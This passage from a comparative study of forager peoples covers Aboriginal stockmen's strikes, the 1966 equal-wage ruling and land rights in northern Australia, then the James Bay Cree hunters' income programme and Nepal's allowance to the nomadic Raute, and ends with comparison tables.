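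The two books disagree more about how much conditions governed people's lives than about the conditions themselves. The Berndts worked on stations owned by an absentee company, and Wootten says relations were often worst on such stations. Some family-run stations were friendlier, but McGrath's evidence does not show that workers had much power over their employers. They had the most freedom in matters that cost the owner little, such as ceremonies and travel in the wet season, and hardly any say over food, pay or leaving for a better job. Kimberley stockmen who later published their memories were proud of having trained the white men sent to manage them, and were not nostalgic about their bosses.

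### Strikes in the Pilbara and at Wave Hill

According to the bargaining formula, owners with no other source of labour should have had to pay well. They avoided this by making the workers' alternatives even worse than their own. Cattle had taken over the waterholes and pasture, police returned people who left, and a 1953 Northern Territory law made it an offence to entice an Aboriginal worker away from an employer.

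For a brief period from 1942, the army and air force hired more Aboriginal people in the Territory than the cattle industry did, and paid them in cash. By 1949 the Territory's administrator complained that many would no longer work without wages.

The largest strike began further south, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, on 1 May 1946. More than 800 workers walked off the stations, most of which raised sheep, and the strike lasted until August 1949, according to SBS's *Remembering the Pilbara Stockmen's Strike*. Many never went back. The strikers could hold out because they found other ways to support themselves, including hunting for skins and mining tin by hand.

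Smaller groups also used the threat of leaving. In 1951 the entire workforce left Thangoo, a Kimberley station, when the manager refused to pay £4 a week. At Mount Hart in 1966 the manager followed departing workers with a rifle and made them come back. They left again and returned only after the owners replaced him the next year.

In August 1966 a stockman named Vincent Lingiari led about eighty people, mostly Gurindji, in a walk-off from Wave Hill, one of the Vestey stations the Berndts had surveyed. Besides pay, *Equal wages, 1963–66* mentions grievances about poor food and about white stockmen who took advantage of Aboriginal women while the Aboriginal men were out with the cattle. The strikers soon asked for their land as well. They camped on it at Daguragu, where at first they had no housing, money or food.

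By 1966 the large stations were already cutting their need for labour, and Vestey's could manage without the Gurindji strikers. The strikers held out because unions and other supporters in the southern cities sent money, and television made the dispute famous. The governor-general turned down their petition for land, according to Australian Unions' *What is the legacy of the 1966 stopwork?* In 1975, nine years after the walk-off, Prime Minister Gough Whitlam came to Daguragu and handed them a lease to part of the land. The Gurindji owed this mainly to southern voters and unions, whose support did not depend on needing stockmen.

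### The equal-wage decision

Five months before the Wave Hill walk-off, Aboriginal workers in the Northern Territory won the right to equal pay. In Australia an *award* sets the minimum pay and conditions for an industry, and the cattle industry's award excluded Aboriginal workers. Most of the Territory's 2,500 Aboriginal pastoral workers earned no more than £3 3s 3d a week, according to *North Australian Workers Union test case*. In 1965 the North Australian Workers Union asked the Commonwealth Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, the federal industrial tribunal, to remove the exclusion.

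Hal Wootten, a junior lawyer for the station owners, was struck fifty years later by how little anyone in the case had known about the people it concerned. The Commission heard thirty days of evidence but no Aboriginal witnesses. The union's advocate regarded equal pay as a matter of principle and saw no need to prove how well anyone worked. Nobody therefore contradicted the owners' claim that only 20 to 25 per cent of Aboriginal stockmen worked to the standard of white employees.

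The owners asked for lower rates for the rest and warned that otherwise the camps would close. Their evidence was self-interested, but they also admitted that Aboriginal labour had been essential to the stations and explained why it soon would not be. The Commission accepted much of this and still refused. It declared in its judgment of March 1966: "There must be one industrial law, similarly applied, to all Australians, Aboriginal or not." It thought a separate rate for Aboriginal workers might create a permanent second-class workforce. It postponed full award wages until December 1968 to give owners time to adjust. A similar ruling in 1967 covered the Kimberley, also from December 1968.

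Before the award, a station supported a whole camp, badly, in return for the work of some of its members. Afterwards it owed each worker a fixed and much larger wage, and owed nothing to anyone else in the camp. Shirley Andrews, a research chemist from Melbourne who had led the campaign for equal wages, later thought the campaigners should have asked for payment to the group as a whole, which would then have decided how to use the money.

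### From stations to town camps

Some owners kept only their best stockmen. Eric Lawford, a Walmajarri man, remembered that the owners of Christmas Creek, in the Kimberley, decided to pay a few workers and make everyone else leave. In January 1969 the people of Christmas Creek were away on their wet-season walk. Staff from another station loaded them, including old people, onto trailers and left them without food at Fitzroy Crossing, on the wrong side of a rising river. Christmas Creek then told the authorities that it would call the police if the people came back.

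Many families ended up in camps on the edges of Fitzroy Crossing, Halls Creek and Derby. Skyring points out that they had been poor on the stations too, but not homeless.

Nobody knows exactly how many jobs disappeared. According to an undated NZ Herald report, northern Australia had 2,000 Aboriginal stockmen in 1966 and only a few dozen later. The first figure looks too low, because the historian Dawn May found nearly 6,000 Aboriginal people in north Queensland's cattle industry alone in 1965. Castle and Hagan consider the effect of award wages on jobs almost impossible to measure, since droughts and voluntary moves also emptied some districts. But they have no doubt that the job losses were large and permanent by the mid-1970s.

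Later census figures show that few of the jobs came back. *Review of Indigenous Employment and Engagement in the Northern Pastoral Industry 2007* (Josif, Ashley and Bubb, 2009) reports that Aboriginal people made up 33 per cent of the population in three Kimberley districts but 13 per cent of workers in farming, forestry and fishing. In four Territory districts, they made up between 47 and 80 per cent of the population but 12.5 per cent of workers in those industries. Their share of jobs on cattle stations was probably even lower.

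### Why the jobs went

The timing of the stations' investment is the best evidence that equal pay was not the only cause of the job losses. Large stations began spending heavily on fences, trap yards and bores from about 1959, when Aboriginal workers still earned about a sixth of the white basic wage. Cattle came to the bores for water, and stockmen could shut them in the yards instead of searching for them. Victoria River Downs spent about £800,000 in the four or five years before the 1965 hearings, and Brunette Downs about £750,000. Castle and Hagan report that easier mustering alone halved the demand for labour. A leading pastoralist told the Commission that owners wanted "a minimum of any type of labour", white or Aboriginal.

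Road trains, which are trucks that pull several trailers, had also begun to replace the drovers who walked cattle to market for weeks. Only 43 Aboriginal drovers remained in 1965, and by 1968, 76 per cent of the cattle moved in the Territory went at least part of the way by road train. The government had built the roads, so public money helped make the drovers unnecessary.

Helicopters came too late to explain the first evictions. According to Josif and colleagues, stations began using them for mustering in the late 1970s. A survey published in 1982 found that an hour of helicopter time cost about as much as a man in a mustering camp for a week. At award wages a station might as well hire the helicopter, but at 1960 wages the man would have been much cheaper. Equal pay therefore probably sped up the switch to helicopters, although the survey did not measure separately how many cattle a helicopter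 and a man could muster.

North Queensland offers a rough test of the wage explanation. May found that about 5,000 of the Aboriginal workers there were already on award wages in 1965, but their numbers fell too. Josif and colleagues warn that many may never have received all their pay. That matters greatly to the workers but less to this test, because an owner who paid wages into a government account bore the cost whether or not the workers received the money. May concluded that new methods of managing cattle had reduced Aboriginal employment as much as equal pay had. Fences and pumps also put San herders out of work on the Ghanzi ranches in Botswana, where there was no ruling on equal wages.

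Wages better explain why people had to leave so suddenly. In the Kimberley, the cash due to a stockman rose from $6–20 a week to about $30. The evictions at Christmas Creek came within weeks of the new rates, and several of those expelled remembered managers giving wages as the reason. The managers had an interest in blaming the Commission, but the timing supports their account.

Beef prices matter more for the evictions of the mid-1970s, when demand for Australian beef fell at home and abroad and stations had to cut costs. Kimberley owners had long paid very low rents for their leases, but the state raised these by 300 per cent from 1969. From 1960 the owners had also taken much of the old-age pension money that the government sent to Aboriginal people through the stations. One station received more than $30,000 for pensioners between 1960 and 1966. A magistrate's investigations in 1965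 and 1966 exposed this abuse. Skyring argues that the Kimberley economy changed so abruptly because owners lost cheap labour, cheap land and the pensions in quick succession.

Many displaced workers could not get unemployment benefit, so it is unlikely to have drawn workers away at first, though some people blame welfare payments for doing so. Officials steered displaced workers towards a training allowance, and anyone who received it was ineligible for the benefit, according to Services Australia's *Government restricts access to equal wages and payments*. But welfare made it easier for owners to evict people. The federal government had promised the Commission that it would look after anyone the new award harmed. John Watson, a former chairman of the Kimberley Land Council, recalled managers telling people that "the welfare mob" had plenty of money for them to live in town.

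New methods of handling cattle would therefore probably have ended most of the jobs even at the old wages. The award made the change faster and harsher, because owners who no longer needed a whole camp's labour also had to pay award wages to the workers they kept. A slower decline would have spared some families the town camps, but it would have left the rest working for a fraction of a white man's pay.

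### Getting land back

The people of Noonkanbah left their station in 1971. *Noonkanbah, a History* says they walked off, but Dickey Cox, one of the traditional owners, remembered that they "were moved off". At Fitzroy Crossing, some became dependent on alcohol and others began to organise. In 1976 a federal fund bought the station's lease for them, and about 200 people returned.

That year the federal parliament passed the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act. It turned Aboriginal reserves into freehold and let traditional owners claim Crown land that nobody else was using. They could claim a cattle station only if Aboriginal people already held its lease. Communities own this freehold together and cannot sell it, which protects it from the sales and tax debts that took so much land from the Plains nations after allotment. They can also refuse most mining exploration, and they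 receive royalties when they allow mining. Aboriginal people held about 30 per cent of the Territory by 1981 and hold about half today.

People who still lived on other owners' stations got much less. A government committee recommended cutting small living areas out of the leases, and Aboriginal communities eventually obtained more than a hundred of these areas. Residents could look after nearby sites, but the areas were too small for cattle.

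In 1992 the High Court, in *Mabo v Queensland*, recognised that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people could have land rights that predated British rule. To hold these rights, known as *native title*, a group must show that it has kept its connection to the land under its own laws and customs, and that governments have not extinguished the rights, for example by granting freehold to someone else. Families whom station owners had evicted could find it harder to show that they had kept their connection.

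Wootten writes that cattle leases remained closed to native title even after Mabo. But in 1996 the High Court held in *Wik Peoples v Queensland* that a pastoral lease does not necessarily extinguish native title, though the leaseholder's rights prevail where the two conflict. In 2020 the Federal Court recognised native title over Wave Hill station, and the cattle company kept its lease. Courts have now recognised native title over roughly two-fifths of Australia. On most of that land, native title holders can hunt, camp and hold ceremonies, but they cannot keep other users out.

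Western Australia had no equivalent of the Northern Territory's land rights law, and the cattle lease at Noonkanbah gave the community no control over what lay underground. So in 1980 the state government was able to send an oil-drilling convoy onto the station under police escort, over the community's objections.

### Why the gaps remain

In the 2021 census, about 56 per cent of Indigenous Australians aged 25 to 64 had a job, compared with about 78 per cent of other Australians. Official estimates for 2020 to 2022 put Indigenous life expectancy at 71.9 years for men and 75.6 for women, 8.8 and 8.1 years less than for other Australians. Employment and life expectancy are lower in remote areas, where Aboriginal people own the most land.

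Much of that land earns little. The NZ Herald reports that Aboriginal communities leased out 10,000 square kilometres in one year, enough for 25,000 cattle. Each animal needed 40 hectares, so a community could own a vast area and still have few cattle to sell. Most of the first reserves were also on land that settlers had not wanted.

The stations that governments bought for Aboriginal communities were often in poor condition. Josif and colleagues describe worn-out fences, broken water systems and overgrazed pasture. The new owners knew how to handle cattle, but previous managers had rarely let them run the business side, and the agencies that were supposed to help often knew more about welfare than about selling beef. When stations failed, neighbours blamed the owners, and people known as excellent stockmen lost that reputation. A few stations did well, including Mistake Creek in the Northern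 Territory, whose managers and staff were all Aboriginal and which had been running successfully for twenty years.

Even a thriving cattle industry could not employ most people in these communities. By 2007 stations were complaining of a shortage of workers, but the estimated shortage in the Territory was only 40 to 300 jobs a year. Local people did not always get these jobs. Some lacked training or a way to get to work, and some were in poor health. The children of the stockmen had grown up in town camps, away from the cattle work their parents had learned as teenagers. Josif and colleagues found that Aboriginal workers tended to stay where managers treated them well and gave them experienced mentors, so employers also contributed to the shortage.

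The national figures also include many people for whom land rights could have done little. Most Indigenous Australians live in cities and regional towns, and many have no share in any land claim. For those who do, income is only one reason to want land. The Gurindji could have gone back to Wave Hill for higher wages, but they camped at Daguragu for years because they wanted to decide for themselves how to live there.

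## Payments to foragers: the James Bay Cree and the Raute

An Aboriginal stockman who lost his job in the Kimberley could get a training allowance in town, but no government would pay him to hunt on his own land. The Canadian province of Quebec has paid Cree families to hunt on theirs since 1976. In western Nepal, the government gives a monthly allowance to the nomadic Raute, who hunt monkeys and carve wooden bowls. The two payments have little in common except that neither state needs the recipients' labour.

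### The dams at James Bay

In April 1971 Quebec's premier, Robert Bourassa, announced a plan to dam rivers that flow into James Bay from the east. The first stage, on the La Grande River, would flood roughly 10,000 square kilometres. Nobody had consulted the about 6,000 Cree in the region, many of whom lived by hunting, fishing and trapping. The builders brought workers from the south, so the Cree could not have held up the dams by refusing to work.

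The Cree and their northern neighbours, the Inuit, went to court instead. Judge Albert Malouf heard months of evidence, much of it from hunters, and on 15 November 1973 he ordered construction to stop. A week later the Quebec Court of Appeal suspended his order because it thought the province's need for electricity outweighed the interests of a few thousand hunters. Construction resumed, and a year later the court overturned Malouf's judgment.

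Quebec still had to negotiate, because its right to the land was in doubt. In 1912 the federal parliament had extended the province north on condition that it get the Indigenous inhabitants to surrender their rights, and Quebec had never done so. In January 1973, in a case from British Columbia, most of the Supreme Court's judges had accepted that Indigenous people could hold title to land without a grant from the Crown. The Cree might therefore have won a final appeal after Quebec had borrowed and spent billions on the dams.

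A signed surrender would remove that risk, and only the Cree and Inuit could provide one. But they were negotiating while the dams went up, so their outside option in the bargaining formula was a hunting territory that would soon be partly under water, plus an uncertain court case.

### What the Cree gave up in 1975

The Cree had no single government when the project began, so in 1974 their chiefs founded the Grand Council of the Crees to negotiate for all the communities. On 11 November 1975 the Cree signed the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement with the Inuit, the two governments and the companies responsible for the dams. The Cree and Inuit surrendered their claims to more than a million square kilometres and received $225 million between them. The Cree also got their own school and health boards.

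The agreement divided the land into three classes. The Cree kept about 5,500 square kilometres around their villages for their own use. They had exclusive hunting and fishing rights on roughly 70,000 more, though Quebec could still develop that land. These two classes covered less than a fifth of their hunting territory. They could also hunt on the rest, but had to share it with other users.

One chapter set up an income programme to ensure that hunting, fishing and trapping would "constitute a viable way of life for the Cree people". Because the programme is part of the agreement, Quebec cannot simply cancel it, and the two sides have revised it together several times. *Income Security for Cree Hunters* (Scott and Feit, 1992) stresses that the programme also depends on the hunters' continued access to land and wildlife. The dams' reservoirs flooded hunting grounds and raised mercury levels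 in fish, an important food for the Cree.

### How the programme pays

A six-member board runs the programme. Quebec and the Cree Nation Government each appoint three members and take turns naming the chair, according to the Office de la sécurité économique des chasseurs cris' *Rapport annuel* (2025), which covers the year to June 2024. Quebec's legislature approves the funding each year.

To qualify, a Cree family must live in Quebec, and a committee in its community must list the head of the family as a hunter. The head must also spend at least 120 days a year in the bush, and more time there than in a paid job. Hunting, mending equipment and preparing traplines all count. The programme pays each adult for up to 240 days a year, or 160 if the family hunts within 50 kilometres of its village. Newly enrolled families can claim 120 days. Older people with long service can cut back without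 leaving the programme.

Families with many children or little other income may also receive a top-up. Leaving aside some special cases, a family's benefit $B$ is

$$B = a\,d + \max\bigl(0,\; G - 0.4\,(a\,d + w)\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the daily rate, $d$ is the number of days for which the adults are paid, and $w$ is the family's other net income. $G$ is a guaranteed amount that depends on the size of the family. The programme subtracts 40 per cent of the family's income from this amount, including the daily payments themselves, and pays whatever is left.

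In 2023–24 the daily rate was $86.96. The guarantee was $5,865 for each adult and $2,348 for each child, plus $2,348 for the household. Suppose each parent in a two-parent family with two children spent 150 days in the bush. Together they would earn $26,088 in daily payments. Their guarantee would be $18,774, and after the deduction they would receive $8,339 of it, for a total of $34,427. One more day would add only about $52, because the top-up would shrink. If they also earned $10,000 from seasonal work on other days, they would lose $4,000 of the top-up, for a net gain of $6,000.

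The programme pays 30 per cent extra for days spent in distant hunting areas. It deducts in full old-age pensions from the top-up and reduces payments to families whose other income is high. The daily rate rose to $90 in 2024–25, according to the Economic Security Program for Cree Hunters' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Most of the money is paid for time spent in the bush, and the top-up made up only 6 per cent of benefits in 2023–24. The average family received $20,707. Benefits provided 68 per cent of enrolled families' total income, and most of the rest came from private pensions and temporary jobs.

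That year the programme covered 1,212 families with 2,054 members, or 9.8 per cent of the Cree living in the region, down from 12.3 per cent two years earlier. Forest fires in the summer of 2023 burned camps and kept people out of the bush, but the number of families had been falling since 2020–21, when it was 1,450. More than half of the family heads were 57 or older, but young people were still joining, and 27 per cent of the heads were under 37. Families that remained in the programme hunted nearly as much as before, averaging 210 paid days each.

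After the fires, the board paid many hunters for days they could not spend in the bush. A patron might also have fed a client's family through a bad season, but a Cree family could claim this help under rules its own leaders had negotiated.

### More hunting, and meat to give away

The best evidence of the programme's early effects comes from Scott and Feit, who concentrated on its first two years. They combined records from the whole region with interviews in all the Cree villages and closer studies of two, Wemindji and Waswanipi. Feit had advised the Cree during the negotiations, so he was not a neutral observer, but he and Scott tested a list of predictions and reported that some failed.

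More people took up intensive hunting after the payments began, and they stayed in the bush longer. Families spent much of the money on equipment and transport that made hunting safer and more efficient. At first hunters killed more animals of many species. Then they worried that the game would not last, and over the next two years they cut their catches of the most heavily hunted species to the old levels. Senior hunters whom the Cree call tallymen in English look after particular hunting territories, which probably made this restraint easier.

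Hunters also still brought home more food than their families needed and gave much of it to relatives and friends. The programme may have helped because it pays by the day rather than for meat, so hunters who give away a moose lose no income, unlike the !Kung families who shared their cattle. Scott and Feit found that access to Cree hunting territories remained generous too, although the larger number of hunters strained it.

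Scott and Feit had expected the payments to draw people away from paid work, but where jobs were available in the villages, hunters only became choosier about which ones they took. They had also expected people to make more use of distant, productive hunting grounds. They found no consistent increase, partly because the programme did not make up for the higher cost of getting there. An extra payment for distant areas now covers some of that cost.

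The payments did little to create other businesses. Scott and Feit also noted that the number of hunters stayed fairly stable while the population grew fast, so hunters made up a shrinking share of it. They mainly compared the years before and after the programme began, and the agreement changed much else at the same time, including Cree government and rights to wildlife. But the daily payment is the most obvious reason more people spent time in the bush.

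Later evidence from Wemindji agrees with this. Oceans North's *Harvesting as a way of life* (2025) credits the programme, and the foresight of the Cree who negotiated it, with helping to keep hunting viable there. Oceans North is a conservation group that works with Indigenous communities, and its account describes one village without testing the programme's effect.

### The 2002 agreement

The Cree and Quebec spent much of the next 25 years in dispute over logging, new dams and promises that the Cree said the governments had not kept. In the early 1990s the Cree campaigned in New York against a project on the Great Whale River. New York's power authority cancelled a large contract to buy Quebec's electricity, and in 1994 Quebec shelved the project. Although Quebec did not need Cree workers to build dams, it needed customers for the electricity, and the Cree could put pressure on Quebec by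 appealing to them.

In February 2002 Quebec and the Cree signed a new agreement, known as the *Paix des Braves*. Quebec promised the Cree at least $70 million a year for most of the next fifty years, with increases linked to the value of the hydropower, timber and minerals produced in the region. The Cree dropped their lawsuits against Quebec, accepted a project that would divert much of the Rupert River, and took over some of Quebec's duties to develop Cree communities. Logging companies had to adapt their plans to Cree family hunting territories.

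Under this agreement, the Cree receive more as the region's output grows, whoever does the work. This link to production is unusual among the cases considered so far. About 70 per cent of those who voted in the Cree communities approved the agreement.

Critics said that their leaders had negotiated in secret and left little time to consider the deal. They also objected to giving up a river for money, and some feared that payments tied to production would give the Cree government a reason to favour more of it. In 2006 about 80 per cent of voters in Chisasibi, Nemaska and Waskaganish, three of the communities most affected, opposed the diversion. It went ahead anyway, and the water began to flow north in 2009. The agreement had strengthened the position of the Cree as a people, but individual villages on the Rupert still could not veto the project.

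The promised share in forestry is also hard to judge. The Cree-Québec Forestry Board, the joint body that oversees the forestry rules, was only starting work on a baseline for measuring what the Cree earn from the industry, according to its *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024).

### Wooden bowls for grain

The nomadic Raute numbered 145 in Nepal's 2011 census. They live in the forests of the western hills, where they hunt macaques and langurs and gather wild roots and fruit. They also carve bowls and storage boxes and trade them to villagers for grain, cloth and tobacco. Several hundred other people called Raute have settled in villages, but the nomads do not regard them as kin.

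*Reciprocity practices of nomadic hunter-gatherer Rāute of Nepal* (Shahu, 2019) describes how the Raute stay independent of the farmers who feed them. They refuse to farm or keep livestock. In their origin story, God made the elder of two brothers a farmer and sent the younger into the forest. They call themselves kings of the forest and say that kings do not pay taxes.

The Raute also refuse to become any farmer's client. They trade with villagers of every caste and have hundreds of ritual friends among them, so no single family controls their supply of grain. If relations go bad in one place, they can move camp. Their neighbours therefore lack the hold over them that patrons have over the BaYaka, though the Raute still need grain and the forest. Some villagers have objected when the Raute cut trees planted under a government reforestation scheme.

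When Shahu first visited the Raute in 2008, their leader asked for a goat, rice and blankets in return for permission to do research, but let him stay even though he could not provide them. Shahu writes that the Raute once thought it sinful to touch money and now regard money as necessary. Some visit markets and restaurants, and they collect donations from organisations. They used to hide their number in the hope of getting more aid, but an allowance paid for each person made it public.

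### Alcohol and child survival among the Raute

*Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal* (Derkx, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 count of 144 nomadic Raute in about 40 households. Of the 121 people who gave information on drinking, only six said they did not drink. The youngest drinker was four years old. A typical drink was a 300-millilitre bottle or cup of commercial rice wine, which contains about as much alcohol as four standard drinks.

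Almost everyone drank, so the researchers compared light drinkers with heavy drinkers, defined as women who had at least three drinks a day and men who had at least four. They took births and deaths from a 2014 census and from records that local workers had kept since 2018. They used a statistical model to estimate a child's chance of reaching 15, allowing for the many living children who were still under 15. They used separate models, based on 42 women's reproductive histories, to predict how many children a woman would have by age 50.

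| Outcome | Sample | Light drinkers | Heavy drinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child survives to 15, by mother's drinking | 32 children | 55% | 30% |
| Child survives to 15, by father's drinking | 56 children | 59% | 40% |
| Children a woman has borne by age 50 | 42 women | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Children still alive when she is 50 | 42 women | 3.2 | 1.65 |

These differences are large but rest on very few people. Only eight children in the first row had died, and ten in the second. The paper is also inconsistent. Its discussion section gives survival as 70 per cent for light drinkers' children and 55 per cent for heavy drinkers' children. In its fertility models, heavy drinkers have smaller families mainly because they have fewer births, and there is no clear effect on the number of children who died, which fits poorly with the large gaps in survival.

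Heavy drinking can harm a pregnancy or lead parents to neglect a sick child. But the researchers asked about drinking in 2022, after the deaths they were trying to explain, and some parents may have started drinking heavily because they had lost a child. Illness or poverty could also have contributed to both the drinking and the deaths.

Raute life expectancy at birth was 27.6 years for females and 21.1 for males. That is shorter than for the !Kung or the Hadza, but longer than estimates for several forager groups in central Africa and South-East Asia. The population does not seem to be collapsing. It was estimated at 105 to 140 in the early 1970s and has stayed near or slightly below 150 since the 2000s. Derkx and colleagues concluded that extinction was not imminent, though a group this small could shrink quickly if drinking got worse.

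### Did the allowances cause the drinking?

Nepal began paying the allowance in 2008 or 2009 through a social security programme for small ethnic groups that the government considers endangered. Derkx and colleagues give both years, perhaps because Nepal's financial year starts in July. Each person received 500 rupees a month at first, 2,000 from 2016–17, and 4,000 by the time of the study.

The paper's summary attributes the rise in drinking to these payments. The best evidence is that the researchers saw drinking bouts, some lasting many days, after the money arrived. Older Raute also said that when they were young the only alcohol was home-made rice wine, which not everyone drank. Cash makes commercial alcohol much easier to buy, so the allowance probably pays for some of the drinking.

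It is much less certain that people would drink less without the allowance. Nobody measured Raute drinking before the payments began, and comparing heavy and light drinkers doesn't help, because both receive the same allowance. The increases in 2016–17 and later could have served as a test if someone had recorded drinking before and after each one. But the Raute were also visiting markets more and receiving more donations in these years, and either could have increased drinking. Foragers elsewhere get alcohol without a state allowance, as BaYaka hunters do from gun owners.

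The allowance has benefits too. It buys rice and medicine, and several elders said they needed to hunt less, enjoyed the free time and found life easier. Derkx and colleagues think these gains may offset the harm from alcohol, but they could not measure the net effect without earlier data on births and deaths.

### Two payments with different terms

| | Cree hunters' programme | Raute allowance |
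|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms | Cree negotiators and the two governments | Nepal's government |
| What the payment depends on | Days in the bush, family size and other income | Membership of the group |
| Rate | $90 a day in 2024–25 | 4,000 rupees a month per person |
| Land | Came with land and hunting rights, in return for a surrender | Came with no land |
| Governing body | Joint board, local committees and a Cree government | Three leaders, with no share in running the programme |
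| Size of the people | About 21,000 | 144 |

After the payments began, the Cree hunted more, while the Raute say they have less need to hunt. This is what one would expect, since the Cree program pays people for each day of hunting and the Raute receive their allowance whatever they do. The Cree program is better at preserving hunting, but it controls people's choices more. A Raute elder can buy rice with the allowance and rest, whereas most Cree families must spend 120 days in the bush each year to stay in the program.

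Land rights and political influence may have mattered as much as the design of the payments. Cree hunters could spend more time in the bush because they had legal rights to hunt there, and their leaders could press Quebec to change rules that did not work. The Raute have no such means of influencing their allowance. At 4,000 rupees each, it costs Nepal about 6.9 million rupees (some $50,000) a year, which the government can easily afford. But the government would lose little by ending the allowance, and the Raute have signed no agreement obliging it to continue. In this respect, they are closer to the !Kung who lived on government food in the 1980s than to the Cree.

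A copy of the Cree programme might not help the Raute. They do not want to own farmland, and a fixed territory would restrict people who escape bad neighbours by moving. A right to camp and cut wood across their usual range would suit them better. A board with paid staff and local committees would also be hard to run for 144 people.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the payments differ in all of them. Quebec is also far richer than Nepal, and researchers mainly measured hunting and sharing among the Cree but drinking and child survival among the Raute. Hunting could flourish in a community with serious social problems. Minutes published by the Cree Nation Government (2025) list housing, gun violence and spousal abuse among delegates' concerns. Nobody can tell from a programme's attendance figures whether it made such problems better or worse.

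The Inuit would be a closer and more informative comparison for the Cree. They signed the same agreement, but their hunting programme channels money through their communities instead of guaranteeing each hunting family an income. For the Raute, a closer comparison would be other small groups in Nepal that receive the same kind of allowance but live settled lives. If drinking in those groups had also risen after the payments began, and had risen more than among neighbours who received nothing, the case against the allowance would be much stronger.

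## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The first table shows what each people faced, and the second shows how they fared. The BaYaka and the Batwa have separate rows, as do the Cree and the Raute, because they fared so differently. "Outside allies" are people or institutions that had some power to help.

| People | What the dominant economy wanted | Outside option | Recognised title | Outside allies | Speed of change |
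|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's last foragers | Cropland | Fish and game, best on coasts and in wetlands | Unknown | Unknown | Abrupt in Denmark, very slow on the Rhine and Meuse |
| BaYaka | Game, labour, healing | Forest, and a choice of patrons | Customary use only | Few | Slow until the logging roads |
| Batwa | Forest without people | None after eviction | Upheld by judges after eviction | Rights groups, African Commission | Sudden |
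| San | Furs, then herders, then pasture | Wild food, until cattle and fences spread | Rare; a court upheld occupation in 2006 | Lawyers | A century in Western Kweneng, about ten years at Ghanzi |
| Ainu | Fish and furs, then labour, then farmland | Salmon and deer, until scarcity and bans | Small plots from 1899 | Few | Two centuries of trade, then decades of settlement |
| Sámi | Taxes and border claims, then farmland | Reindeer and fish | Tax lands, later rights of use | Supreme Court | Over a century |
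| Plains nations | Robes, then hides and land | Bison, until the 1880s | Treaties, then family plots | Few with any effect | Little more than ten years |
| Aboriginal stockmen | Land and cheap labour, then land alone | Very little | Almost none until the 1970s | Unions, southern voters | About ten years |
| Cree | Rivers for dams | Hunting, under threat of flooding | Unsurrendered claim, then an agreement | A judge, later New York's electricity buyers | A few years |
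| Raute | Wooden bowls | Forest, and many buyers | None | Government, aid organisations | Slow |

| People | Land | Autonomy | Numbers | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's last foragers | Lost in Denmark, long kept in the wetlands | Unknown | Few local descendants in Denmark, many in the wetlands | Unknown |
| BaYaka | Shrinking use of the forest | Partial | Fairly stable | Meat but little cash |
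| Batwa | Lost | Lost | No good figures | Malnutrition and disease |
| San | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Nearly 40,000 in Botswana by 1989 | About 75% unemployed at Ghanzi in 1964 |
| Ainu | Mostly lost | Lost | Fell by a quarter or more in 1800–1850 | Close to their neighbours' on some measures |
| Sámi | Rights of use on land the state claims | Partial | No comparable figures | No comparable figures |
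| Plains nations | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | High child mortality in 1900 | Incomes about a fifth below other Native nations' |
| Aboriginal stockmen | Lost, then partly regained | Partly regained | No comparable figures | Indigenous lives about eight years shorter |
| Cree | Small area of their own, wider hunting rights | Own government | Grew fast | Secure income for hunters, poor housing |
| Raute | Own none, still use the forest | Kept | Steady at about 145 | Life expectancy under 28 |

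Land, autonomy, population and welfare often moved in different directions. The Ainu now claim public assistance at nearly the same rate as their neighbours, but they have lost their rivers and almost all the speakers of their language. The Raute have kept their independence but die young. Aboriginal people own about half of the Northern Territory, but most of that land earns them little. Giving each people a single score would require deciding how much income a homeland is worth. The Sioux nations have left more than a billion dollars in compensation for the Black Hills untouched, so they clearly value the land more than the money.

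### Being useful

People could often stay where they were while a stronger society found them useful. The Matsumae domain kept Japanese settlers out of Ainu territory while it depended on trade with the Ainu. The Swedish Crown upheld Sámi rights to their tax lands while it wanted Sámi taxpayers, and Australian cattlemen let whole Aboriginal camps remain on their stations while they relied on Aboriginal labor. All three protections weakened when the stronger side's interests changed.

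Being needed for their labour did much less to improve the terms on which people stayed. The San of Western Kweneng lost standing in the same decades that the Kgalagadi most needed their labour. Ainu fishery workers and Aboriginal stockmen were essential to their employers but lived in conditions close to slavery. An employer who badly needs workers can raise their pay or make it harder for them to leave, and station owners who had the support of the police made it harder to leave.

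Usefulness was not enough to protect a group, and it was not always necessary. Girjas, the Cree and the Raute all kept a good deal although the dominant economy had little use for their work. But groups with no other protection suffered badly when their work was no longer needed. At Ghanzi and in the Kimberley, they were evicted within a few years.

### Being able to leave

The ability to leave has protected foragers better, at least in preserving their autonomy. BaYaka hunters can hide meat from a gun owner because he cannot stop them from going back to the forest. The !Kung at Dobe got through the drought of 1964 on wild food while the herders' crops failed. The Raute move camp when villagers turn hostile.

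The Plains nations are the clearest evidence that being able to live without farmers did not reliably protect foragers. With horses, bison and stores of pemmican, they were probably better able to live independently than any other people in the table, and they lost that ability in little more than ten years. Denmark's coastal foragers also had plenty to eat without farmers, and farmers replaced them anyway. At Dobe, nobody was trying to remove the !Kung, but the herders' goats and cattle destroyed their refuge by grazing it.

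In each case, the group's outside option was a place it could not stop others from taking or ruining. Poor land is safer from farmers, but it may not support many people. The Hadza have kept foraging where crops and livestock do badly, but their effective population size still fell sharply.

### Holding title

Legal title helped Girjas, the Cree and the Aboriginal owners of freehold in the Northern Territory. It did not protect the Sioux, whose treaty Congress broke within ten years, or the families who lost their allotments to buyers, lenders and tax collectors. The Batwa of Kahuzi-Biega won a ruling that the forest is theirs but still cannot live in it.

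A ban on sales does not by itself protect land. The Northern Territory's freehold cannot be sold, while many American allotments could be. But Ainu plots also carried a ban for decades, and the state still took back a fifth of the land and later transferred another quarter to tenants.

The cases differ more clearly in whether a court could make the state obey. Sweden's Supreme Court could order county officials to stop selling permits, and they stopped. In 1903 the U.S. Supreme Court let Congress override a treaty, and the African Commission had no means of making the Congolese government obey. Even good courts can be slow, and the Sioux waited 57 years for a judgment that gave them money instead of the land.

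### Slow and fast change

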